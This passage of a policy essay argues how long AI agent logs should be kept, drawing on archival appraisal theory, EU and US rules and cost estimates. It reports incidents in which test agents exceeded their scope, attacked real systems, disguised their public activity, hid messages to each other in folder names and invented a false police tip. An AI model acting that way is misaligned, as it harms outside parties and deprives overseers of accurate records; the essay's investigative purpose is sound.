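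AISI discovered the problem from a record of network traffic. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the tests began examining the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised AISI's longer technical report, calls this a quarantine. Isolating a machine stops an agent about as well as erasing the machine does, and leaves the disk for investigators to examine.

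Staff found the other actions by searching all the runs, first with automated scans and then by hand. By then, the earliest actions were three days old. As in the OpenAI case, the transcripts had contained the evidence for some time, but nobody looked for it until a different kind of record gave them a reason to.

The transcripts were also valuable because the public traces were unreliable. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI and GitHub, the site that hosted the project, later removed what the agent had left there, so anyone who wants to verify what happened now depends on copies that one of them kept.

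AISI knew what instructions the agent had received in each run, so it could rule out a mistake in the prompt as the full explanation for the misbehavior. In some runs, the mistake had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that the whole situation was fictional, and described the evidence so far as mixed. It also could not say how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions. It found no evidence of real harm. The wording of the technical report, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) on a blog, is slightly more cautious, stating that no harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge". AISI has also begun to check past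 evaluations for similar behaviour, which it can do only where the logs still exist.

### Anthropic's searches and the false police tip

Anthropic found its first incidents by searching old logs. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a review in July covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, far larger search turned up four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

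The instructions and the network settings contradicted each other, so an investigator needed a record of both. The instructions alone would have suggested that a model had broken out of its simulation, while the network settings alone would have suggested that it had knowingly attacked a real company.

It is harder to establish what the models believed. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic took a transcript from Mythos 5, edited it to make clearer that the situation was real, and let the model continue. The model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could check the analysis. This is some evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real, but its response to an edited transcript is not a record of what it originally believed.

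Anthropic also wrote that its Claude models had never tried to conceal evidence in these incidents. In AISI's tests, however, the Claude model Mythos 5 disguised what it had done. Both accounts may be accurate, since a model can behave differently in different tasks.

The false police tip was a much smaller event, and Anthropic took longer to notice it. The company disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the event to 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending information to the police. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The page contained no description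 of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

At least two records of the tip existed. The police had the message itself, but a spam filter caught it and it never reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic presumably discovered the tip in its stored transcripts, since it could quote both the model's message and its instructions. The discovery came about two months after the event, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". The tip was not among the four incidents from the larger search, which all took place in cybersecurity tests. If that search covered the run at all, it was probably designed to find hacking, so a polite message in a web form would not have stood out.

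The model's instructions help to explain what went wrong, but not why it invented a memory. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably detect such behaviour.

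### The limits of evidence from tests

Most of these events happened in tests or in companies' internal use of their own models, where evidence is unusually easy to keep. OpenAI ran the models, the scaffold and the software server, and could retrieve the models' reasoning traces without exposing a customer's private messages. The online shop's refund agent would be harder to investigate, because the shop, the developer and the payment company might each hold part of the evidence and delete it on a different date. The gaps in OpenAI's transcripts are therefore probably smaller than those an investigator would find after an incident with a product in ordinary use.

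The tests are also a poor guide to how often deployed agents misbehave, because the testers had switched off safeguards that customers normally have. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a public product's scaffold and system prompt.

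## Can archival appraisal decide which logs to keep?

Anthropic discovered its model's false police tip about two months after the event. Until then, nobody had a reason to pick that run's log out of millions. An organisation that cannot or does not want to keep every log has to choose which to keep before it knows which will matter. Archivists have argued for a century about how to make such choices, and their main theories would lead to very different selections.

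Suppose the online shop now has three agents, which together complete a million runs a year. An enquiry agent answers questions about deliveries and opening hours, and completes 900,000 of the runs. The refund agent completes 95,000. A maintenance agent, which looks after the shop's servers, completes the other 5,000. It can run code, install software and use administrator passwords.

### Leaving the choice to the office

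The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, when the papers of the First World War were, by one estimate, as bulky as everything the Public Record Office in London already held. He nevertheless thought that archivists should not choose which records to keep. He believed records were good evidence because people kept them for their own business, without historians in mind. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) explains that he feared an archivist who selected records would bring "an element of his personal judgment" into the collection. He held that only the office that made the records could legitimately destroy them, and that it should base the decision on its practical needs.

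Jenkinson's "Golden Rule" for an office was that it should keep its papers so complete and orderly that, if an accident wiped out the whole staff, their successors could carry on with as little inconvenience as possible.

New staff at the shop would need the system prompts, configuration records, tool documentation and files on open complaints. These take up little space, and an investigator would want most of them too. But staff don't need the transcript of a finished refund to issue the next one, so under the Golden Rule the shop could delete nearly all of its million transcripts.

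Jenkinson's argument also assumes that the office has no stake in what its records will prove, but a company whose agent has caused harm does. Hans Booms, a former president of the German Federal Archives, recalls in *Überlieferungsbildung* that he learned to distrust officials' advice about their own files. Some timid officials wanted to destroy everything they had been involved in, and others wanted to keep it all.

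OpenAI's first set of transcripts, which was selected by keyword, showed that the worry about personal judgement still applies to agent logs. When someone selects the logs that look suspicious, their idea of what is suspicious shapes the collection that later investigators receive.

### Weighing what the records contain

Tschan notes that the US government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in its entire earlier history. Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives concluded that archivists had to choose which records to keep, and he divided the value of records to later users into two kinds. Evidential value is what records show about how an organisation was set up and how it worked. Informational value is what they contain about the people, things and events the organisation dealt with.

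Schellenberg (1956), in *Evidential Values*, usually thought an archive could document a programme's work by keeping summaries of its transactions, a selection of the significant ones and a selection of typical ones. The Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices during the Second World War, used this approach to reduce the records of its main programmes to less than 1% of the total. Schellenberg also wanted complete sets of an agency's instructions to its staff, including those no longer in force. Under this approach, the shop would keep every version of the system prompts, monthly counts of runs and refunds, the logs of disputed cases and a few ordinary logs. If it kept logs for 1% of a million runs, it would have logs for 10,000 runs.

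Schellenberg (1956), in *Informational Values*, proposed three tests for judging informational value. A record passes the test of uniqueness if the same information doesn't exist elsewhere in as complete and usable a form. The amount of a refund fails because the payment company also has it, while the reasoning trace passes. Records do well on the test of form if they pack many facts into a small space and outsiders can use them without expensive equipment. Agent logs do badly on this test because they are long and repetitive. The test of importance depends on who will want the information and why. Schellenberg admitted that nobody could know this with certainty, and advised archivists to apply the other two tests first.

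Some of this advice depends on assumptions that agents do not meet. Schellenberg held that records are generally less valuable lower in an administrative hierarchy, and quoted his colleague Philip Bauer's observation that notable events at the bottom usually get reported upwards. But agents do not reliably report their own misconduct, and an archive of management reports would have preserved almost none of the warning signs in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's agents.

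Schellenberg also saw little reason to keep the raw data of laboratory experiments, because scientists can repeat them. He thought archives might be justified in keeping the raw data of weather observations, which nobody can repeat. An agent run is more like a weather observation, because the web pages it read may change and the developer may withdraw the model.

Significant cases are also hard to choose because the shop has to decide whether to keep an agent's log before it knows whether the run had any consequences. The National Archives selected case files of the National Labor Relations Board by the issues involved, the case's influence on later decisions and procedure, the intensity of public interest, the effect on the economy, and any accompanying strikes. An archivist can judge most of these by reading a closed file.

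### Judging the activity before the document

Later archivists gave up trying to predict what researchers would want. In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage* (1972), Booms traced archivists' judgements of value to the society they live in. Booms argued that value is not a property of the record, and later wrote that choosing records for future historians "required archivists to be clairvoyants". In the United States, Helen Samuels proposed starting from what an institution does, then asking which records it produces and which it fails to produce.

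The Canadian archivist Terry Cook developed a similar approach called macroappraisal. In *Building an Archives*, Cook (1996) describes first selecting the functions, activities and record creators that need documenting, and then turning to the records. The Society of American Archivists says that microappraisal, a review of the records themselves, comes after macroappraisal. According to *From the Top Down*, the National Archives of Canada began working this way in 1991.

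Macroappraisal would begin with the shop's three activities rather than its million transcripts. A wrong answer about opening hours wastes a customer's trip, a wrong refund loses somebody money, and a mistake on the servers could expose every customer's address. The shop would therefore keep all 5,000 maintenance runs, most or all of the refund runs and a small part of the 900,000 enquiries. Samuels's question about missing records is also useful, because the shop may find that its most powerful agent has no full log.

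Luciana Duranti objected that archivists who judge records by their source are still judging content, because they assume that an important source produces important documents. Terry Eastwood, another archival scholar, asked what a source was supposed to be important in relation to (Tschan quotes both). This is a serious problem for a national archive that hopes to represent a whole society. The shop has the much narrower aim of being able to explain harm, so it can rank its agents by how much harm they could do. Archival theory cannot supply that ranking, so the shop needs people who understand security, payments and the agents themselves.

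### If a log matters only after an incident

The file that an agent left on OpenAI's software server in the spring might have looked like a minor workaround to a reviewer at the time. A reviewer who judged runs one by one would probably have discarded the log of that run and the log of the false police tip. Reading the first log more closely would not have helped much, because the events that later made it important had not yet happened.

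This argument is strong against judging individual runs but weaker against judging classes of runs. In *How Goes it with Appraisal?* (1993), Eastwood describes appraisal as a kind of projection from past cases to future ones, in which archivists weigh the likely harm of not having the records against the benefit of having them. Although nobody can predict which maintenance run will go wrong, an agent with administrator passwords could clearly do more damage than one that gives out opening hours.

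The shop could base its ranking on whether each agent can spend money, change data, run code or send messages to outsiders. It could also consider whether the agent holds passwords, whether a person approves its actions, and whether anyone can reverse them.

The answers must describe what an agent can do, which may differ from what its owner intended. A ranking based on OpenAI's plan for its test agents would have put them far too low. Anthropic's model could submit forms on live websites when it sent the false tip, although its job of inventing example tasks sounds harmless. A ranking based on what the model could do would have taken this ability into account.

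A ranking can also reflect wishful thinking. In 1972 Booms proposed that archivists draw up a "documentation plan", a list of the events that people at the time considered important, and use it to select records. West German archivists ignored the idea, while East German archivists publicly attacked Booms but adopted the plan under another name. They finished a version in 1984, classified it, and never used it to appraise any files. The plan, which Booms first saw in 1991, was full of party slogans and described East Germany's last years as the triumph of socialism, although the country's economy was close to ruin.

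A company that selects logs by its own published risk assessment could make a similar mistake. If it believes an agent is safe, it will keep few of the logs that could prove otherwise. Booms recommended preserving the East German plan alongside the records so that historians could compare the two. The company should likewise keep each version of the ranking it uses to select logs, with the reasons for it, so that an investigator can see why some logs are missing.

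### What a random sample can catch

Even a good ranking still leaves the 900,000 enquiry runs, and one of those could do harm, for example if the agent told a customer that a faulty heater was safe to use. The shop could keep a random 1% of these runs, or about 9,000. If a fault occurs in k runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^k.

| Runs with the fault, out of 900,000 | Average number in the sample | Chance of keeping at least one |
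|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 500 | 5 | 99% |

The sample is good evidence about common faults but nearly useless for finding out what happened in a single disaster. It also provides examples of normal behaviour for comparison. An investigator who has only the log of the heater conversation cannot tell whether the agent's carelessness was unusual.

Schellenberg warned archivists not to confuse their selections with statistical samples. Archivists keep records for unknown uses, but a statistician has to know in advance how a sample will be used. The shop knows one use in advance, estimating how often the agent makes mistakes, and that requires a random sample. If staff pick interesting runs by hand, the share of mistakes among them is not a reliable estimate of the share among all runs.

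Sampling single runs works badly when agents cooperate. If an organisation keeps each run independently with a 1% chance, it will keep both sides of a two-agent exchange only once in 10,000 cases on average. A 1% sample of the roughly 1,200 transcripts from OpenAI's first message board would have preserved about 12, hardly enough to show who was organising whom.

American archivists faced a related problem with the files of poor farmers who had received government loans during the Depression. They kept only 3% of the files, but they kept every file from typical counties in 134 farming areas rather than a few from everywhere, so a reader could still study a whole community. The shop could similarly keep every run from a few randomly chosen days, or every run that used the same shared server on those days. The kept logs would not show a fault confined to other days, so it would be sensible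 to keep some randomly chosen single runs as well.

Selection works much better if it is delayed. The shop could keep everything for a few months, set aside any run that leads to a complaint or an alert, and only then reduce the rest to a sample. If the customer with the heater complains within that time, the log still exists. If a harm comes to light later, there is only a 1% chance that the sample includes its log.

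### What public archives have told agencies

Government archives have begun to apply these ideas to AI, though mostly to the work of office staff. The US National Archives sent federal agencies a memo on the subject on 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Its central rule is that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the resulting material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether officials rely on it for a decision, circulate it or build it into an agency system.

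The memo illustrates the rule with an agency that stores an audit trail of everything its employees do on an AI platform. The trail becomes a record if the security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and captures the trail for an investigation. Retaining the trail does not by itself make it a record.

This works only if the trail still exists when the suspicion arises. Agencies do not need an approved retention schedule to dispose of material that is not a record, so an agency could lawfully delete its trails every week and leave a later investigator with nothing to capture. The rule protects evidence only once somebody recognises it as evidence, and the incidents of 2026 went unrecognised for days or months. Logs on a developer's servers are even less protected. Under the memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that an outside platform passively stores,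 unless the agency downloads it or otherwise captures it for official use.

The National Archives was mainly addressing AI tools that assist employees. Its memo lists five common uses: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. In each, an employee reads the result and decides what to do with it. If the employee ignores the answer, little is lost when the prompt disappears. An agent that pays a refund, however, has already acted, and there may be no employee who remembers why.

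An agency could argue from the same memo that an agent's log is a record from the start, because the agency relies on the agent's decisions and has built the agent into its systems. Federal law also requires agencies to document necessary actions and protect the financial and legal rights of the people affected. This is probably the better reading for an agent that pays out public money. But the memo also points to a way of deleting much of the log quickly, because agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An official could plausibly classify a reasoning trace as intermediary and delete it once the payment had gone through. The National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge, and that guidance could usefully cover agents that act without supervision.

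The National Archives of Australia has a rule that fits agents better. The more an agency relies on a system to make decisions, the more supporting records it should keep. These can include the prompts, inputs and sources, the criteria for decisions, and records of the system's design and testing. Agencies can usually destroy the prompts behind routine drafts when they no longer need them. If an agency cannot capture the prompts and inputs that its own risk assessment calls for, the Archives advises it to consider whether it should use AI for that purpose at all. For the shop, this would mean not giving the maintenance agent administrator passwords until a working log was in place.

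Under New Zealand Government guidance, an agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public may need to keep a representative sample of the conversations, especially where the chatbot does work that a person would otherwise do. It may also need to keep the source material behind the answers and any advice that counts as official communication. Keeping that advice matters because a sample would usually miss the one conversation in which the chatbot gave somebody bad advice about a benefit. The agency would have to recognise such conversations as they happened, so it would again face the problem of judging runs one by one.

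### Is storage too expensive?

Archivists of paper had to select partly because shelves and staff cost money. The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025) warn that storing every prompt and output of a large public AI system may also cost too much. An agency that decides not to store them should still document its reasons and how it uses the prompts and outputs.

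A rough calculation suggests that the storage itself is cheap. Take a company much larger than the shop, with agents that work for hours at a time. They complete 10,000 runs a day, each run contains 5 million tokens, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

10,000 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 200 billion bytes, or 200 GB a day

Over a year this comes to about 73 terabytes (TB). At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, close to what large cloud providers have typically charged for standard storage, keeping one year's logs would cost about $1,800 a month, or $22,000 a year. If the company kept every log for seven years, it would eventually hold 511 TB and pay about $153,000 a year.

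Running the agents costs far more than storing their logs. They process 50 billion tokens a day, which would cost $25,000 even at 50 cents per million tokens. Storing that day's logs for a year costs $60, or about a quarter of one per cent of that. The real volume could be several times higher if the logs include screenshots or copies of databases. It could also be lower, because text compresses well and scaffolds often resend the same conversation to the model at every step. Neither would change the comparison much. Almost any company that can afford such agents can afford to store their logs, though a small agency on a fixed budget might still struggle to pay for the staff time.

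Tschan quotes Schellenberg's second reason for selecting, which is that scholars "cannot find their way" through huge quantities of records. Reading agent logs in detail is expensive. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research cost about $300 per transcript in computing credits, and at that rate studying a single day's runs at the larger company would cost $3 million. A simple search, like Anthropic's of hundreds of millions of transcripts, costs far less per transcript. A company can make a large store easier to search by recording the time, agent, tools and outside addresses for each run. Deleting logs would also make the store smaller, but it might remove the log that somebody is looking for.

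Privacy and security are better reasons to select. The larger company's 73 TB would contain customers' messages, internal documents and perhaps passwords, and a single thief could take all of it. Encryption and strict limits on access reduce that risk, but only deleting the logs removes it. The risk of theft or exposure grows the longer the company keeps a log. Customers also have an interest in the company not keeping every conversation for years in case one turns out to matter.

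The logs that investigators most need are often the most dangerous to keep. The maintenance agent ranks highest because it holds administrator passwords, which also make its log the most attractive to a thief. The scaffold can reduce this conflict by replacing each password with a label before it writes the entry. The label should show which account the password belonged to and how the agent obtained it, since an investigator will need to know both. Customers' private messages have no equally simple solution, because the agent may have misunderstood the message itself, and an investigator would then need to read it.

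### A sample schedule for the shop

The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services offers a useful model for turning a ranking into a retention schedule. It ranks AI systems by their effect on people. A system that helps staff find forms has a low impact, a public chatbot about routine services has a moderate impact, and a system that decides on medical benefits has a high impact. In its example schedule, an agency that stores prompts and outputs keeps those from low-impact systems until it has no more business use for them, those from moderate-impact systems for one year, and those from high-impact systems for seven years.

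That schedule would need an important change for agents. It lists log files of system events separately from prompts and outputs, and even a high-impact agency is allowed to destroy those files once it no longer needs them to manage the system. Destroying a chatbot's log files loses little, because the conversation is most of what happened. But an agent's tool calls and error messages could easily end up in those files, and the agency might then keep the customer's request for seven years and delete the record of the payment attempt after a month.

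The following schedule keeps the parts of a log together. The periods are illustrations, and a longer period required by law would override them.

| Records | Enquiry agent (low risk) | Refund agent (moderate risk) | Maintenance agent (high risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log of every run | 90 days | 2 years | 7 years |
| Random sample after that: 1% of single runs, plus all runs from four days a year | To the end of year 2 | To the end of year 7 | None needed |
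| Runs with a complaint, an alert, a crash or a human override | 2 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| Configuration records and change logs | Life of the agent plus 7 years | Life of the agent plus 7 years | Life of the agent plus 7 years |
| Logs connected with a known incident | Until the investigation and any legal hold end, then 7 years | Same | Same |
| Risk rankings and a list of what the shop deleted, and when | Permanently | Permanently | Permanently |

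The shortest retention period is 90 days because a limit of 30 or 60 days would have lost the earliest traces in the OpenAI case. Even 90 days leaves little margin, and a company whose customers tend to complain late should keep its logs longer.

Keeping the refund agent's logs for two years gives customers and the payment company time to notice errors. If complaints nearly always arrive within a few months, the shop could choose a shorter period to protect its customers' privacy. The maintenance logs are worth keeping longer because there are few of them and a stolen password or hidden program may be discovered years after the run responsible for it.

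Configuration records stay for the same time in every column because they are small and contain hardly any personal information.

The shop should review the ranking whenever it gives an agent a new tool. For example, if the enquiry agent could change delivery addresses, a fraudster could use it to redirect parcels, so the shop should move that agent's logs to the refund agent's column before the new tool goes live.

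## How long should logs be kept?

Under its sample schedule, the shop keeps the enquiry agent's full logs for 90 days. If the agent wrongly tells a customer on 1 March that a faulty heater is safe, the shop can still put a hold on the log after a complaint on 10 May, but by the time of a fire in June the log will almost certainly have been deleted.

An event's log survives only if somebody places a hold on it before the retention period runs out. If the event happens on day t, the hold starts on day h, and the company deletes logs once they are more than R days old, the log survives when

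h − t ≤ R

The delay h − t includes the time to discover the incident and the time to then place the hold. If a company places holds immediately, the share of incidents it can investigate is the share it discovers within R days.

A company therefore needs to know how long its incidents take to come to light, but there is little evidence on this for agents. In the incidents of 2026, the delay was about three days for AISI's test runs, eight days for the attack on Hugging Face and two months for the false police tip. Keeping logs for 7 days would have preserved the complete evidence in only the first case, 30 days in the first two, and 90 days in all three.

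Three cases are too few to base a rule on, and they probably make short retention periods look better than they are. Anthropic seems to have found the tip in its stored transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it might never have found the tip, and the known incidents would include only those discovered quickly. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can never use them to discover an older incident, and may conclude that 30 days is enough. Complaints, payment disputes and reports from outsiders are fairer evidence, because they can arrive after the log has been deleted.

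### The Hugging Face dates under different rules

The table uses dates from OpenAI's technical report to show what different retention periods would have saved. The retention rules are invented, and the table assumes that OpenAI placed a hold on 19 July, the day of the alert. It does not describe what OpenAI deleted.

| Retention period | Oldest log left on 19 July | What investigators would have had |
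|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 12 July | The end of the attack on Hugging Face, but not its beginning |
| 30 days | 19 June | The whole attack, and the agents' capture of administrator rights over the software server on 26 June |
| 60 days | 20 May | Also the agents' use of that server to reach the internet, by 26 May |
| 90 days | 20 April | Also the file of 8 May and the first notes |
| Six months | 19 January | All of this, with three months to spare |

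On 19 July, the earliest logs of the July activity were 11 days old and the file from 8 May was 72 days old. A 30-day rule would have kept the logs of the attack but deleted those of its origins. On 8 July, agents began hiding messages to each other in folder names. An investigator with only the July logs might have thought the agents had invented the idea of a message board that week. OpenAI reports that these agents ran on a model trained while the earlier message board was in use. Without the May logs, it would be hard to investigate whether the model had picked up the habit in training.

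An earlier hold would have worked as well as a longer retention period. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The file of 8 May was then 18 days old, so a hold placed that day would have saved the log even under a 30-day rule. By the security alert of 27 June, the log was 50 days old. The hold in May would have had to cover every run that had written to the server, not just the run the team saw.

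### What the EU requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping some logs of high-risk AI systems, but as of December 2026 this duty does not yet apply. High-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III of the Act) and those built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I).

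The rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires such systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, or to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and any input that led to a match. It does not mention prompts or reasoning traces. A company could plausibly argue that a timed list of tool calls is enough, although such a list would rarely show why an agent did something.

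A system's provider and its deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds an agent for its own use could be both provider and deployer. *Article 19*, in the law firm activeMind.legal's copy of the text, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's.

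Six months is therefore a minimum. Suppose an employer uses an agent to sort job applications, and the agent marks down everyone who has taken a career break. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, so the pattern may not emerge for a year or more. A retention period appropriate to that agent's purpose would have to be long enough for somebody to notice the pattern.

Providers must keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this documentation includes the version of the system, its relation to earlier versions, and the versions of relevant software. If the employer's agent goes on sale in 2028, an inspector in 2037 could still read how it was meant to work, but might find no log of how it treated any applicant.

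The period for enforcement is also longer than the minimum for keeping logs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office five years from an infringement to fine the companies it supervises. A company could lawfully delete the relevant logs four and a half years before that deadline.

The same regulation postponed the duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for it. They did not change the six-month and ten-year periods.

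A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems intended for their use comply. Developers often replace the model behind an agent, so many agents may soon lose the exemption, but companies could dispute whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

The European Commission says the Act does not treat agents as a separate category, so an agent has to meet the high-risk duties only if its use makes it high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside them. The answer is less clear for agents sold as general assistants. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, a system that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes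 high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, adds that the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole, so splitting a hiring tool into several small agents would probably not avoid the duty. The guidelines will not be binding even when final.

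OpenAI's test agents would probably have fallen outside these rules, since they ran on an unreleased research model in an internal evaluation. A company that keeps only the logs the law requires could therefore have no legal minimum for the runs in which the best-documented incidents so far have happened.

A written policy may also not be enough for companies covered by the Act. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

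### A security rule that became shorter

Security teams have faced the same problem for longer, because an intruder may be inside a network for months before anyone notices. In 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set logging requirements in its memorandum *M-21-31*. To meet them, the government hosting service Cloud.gov applied retention periods of 12 months in active storage, where staff can search the logs at once, and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower, according to its *M-21-31 compliance*.

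In May 2026, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded the memorandum with immediate effect, to contain costs and reduce red tape. According to Cloud.gov's *Retention policy*, logs must now be searchable for six months after creation and retrievable for 12 months. The new memorandum also covers systems that outside companies run for an agency, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports that at least one analyst feared the change could do harm.

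Even the shorter periods would have covered everything in the Hugging Face table. But these rules are for system and network logs, and an agency might delete its agents' transcripts much sooner. AISI discovered its incident from network traffic, then used the transcripts to understand it. If an agency kept network logs for a year and transcripts for 30 days, it could learn in June that its agent had sent files to a strange address in January and have no record of why. It makes sense to keep the logs needed to explain an incident for at least as long as those used to detect it.

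The distinction between searchable and retrievable logs is also useful for agents. A company could let its engineers search recent transcripts and require a manager's approval to restore older ones. The older transcripts would remain available for investigations, but staff could not browse them.

### What the companies behind the models keep

A deployer's retention schedule does not control the developer's copy of a log, which may be deleted sooner. Ezell and colleagues recorded that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI usually kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Google's usual limit for such logs was 55 days for the Gemini API.

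In the Hugging Face case, none of these defaults would have kept logs from 8 May. Google's 55-day default would have kept the evidence from 26 May, with one day to spare.

AI developers change their retention policies often and set them for purposes other than archiving. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced a five-year retention period for conversations whose users allowed it to train models on them, and kept the 30-day period for users who refused. A developer's retention period could shorten without much warning, so a deployer should keep its own copy of anything it may need.

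The longer retention period for violations works like an automatic early hold, because the company keeps conversations that its software flags. However, this software is mainly designed to catch people misusing a model. The customer who received £4,000 for a £40 kettle had done nothing wrong, so the software would probably not flag that run, and the developer would delete it on the usual date.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer stores no inputs or outputs by default unless the law requires it. R is then zero in the survival condition, so no hold can be placed in time. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict eligibility criteria could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. This is reasonable for deliberate harm, because a developer can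 refuse customers it does not trust, but it does little to prevent accidents, which happen to careful customers too. A hospital might have good reasons for not wanting its patients' details on a developer's servers, but if it gives an agent access to prescriptions, it needs to keep a complete log itself.

For ordinary customers, Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that can be extended, and a longer period for riskier settings even when nobody has reported a problem. Their examples of riskier settings are agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases through a user's accounts, or view material related to weapons. They do not say how many days the default should be. Based on the survival condition, one way to choose is to look at how long complaints and other outside reports have taken to arrive, and make the period long enough to cover most of them.

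### The case for deleting logs on time

The same figures can also justify an upper limit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, a principle called storage limitation. Investigating incidents is a legitimate purpose, but a company can't explain why it needs two years of logs rather than six months just by saying they might be useful one day. If a shop can show that 95% of complaints arrive within four months, its case for keeping logs for six months is much stronger, and its case for keeping everything for ten years is much weaker.

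The GDPR allows longer storage for archiving in the public interest, which helps a national archive. A shop that keeps customer conversations in case its own software goes wrong would struggle to claim the same exception. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where EU data protection law provides otherwise.

Longer periods expose more people to a breach. The enquiry agent completes 900,000 runs a year, so at any moment the shop holds about 74,000 of its logs under a 30-day rule, 222,000 under a 90-day rule and 450,000 under a six-month rule. The benefit grows more slowly. If ten of the agent's conversations each year cause harm, and the shop discovers only 2% of such cases between the third and sixth months, extending the period from 90 days to six months would save one useful log every five years. But a thief who broke in on any day of those five years could take about 228,000 more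 conversations than under the 90-day rule.

The calculation looks different for the more dangerous maintenance agent. Keeping its logs for seven years means holding only 35,000 of them.

People also expect a conversation they delete to be erased. Someone who deletes a conversation with an agent about a debt or an illness has made a choice that the company appeared to offer. If the company keeps a hidden copy for investigators, it should tell users before the conversation starts. Some users will then be less open with the agent, which is a drawback when they need its help.

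### The order to keep ChatGPT's deleted conversations

In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting the conversations of a large part of ChatGPT's users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's output for copied passages, but OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. The publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence.

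On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, until further notice. These included conversations that users had deleted and those that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid subscriptions, and ordinary API customers. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers, or API customers with zero-retention agreements, whose conversations it had never stored.

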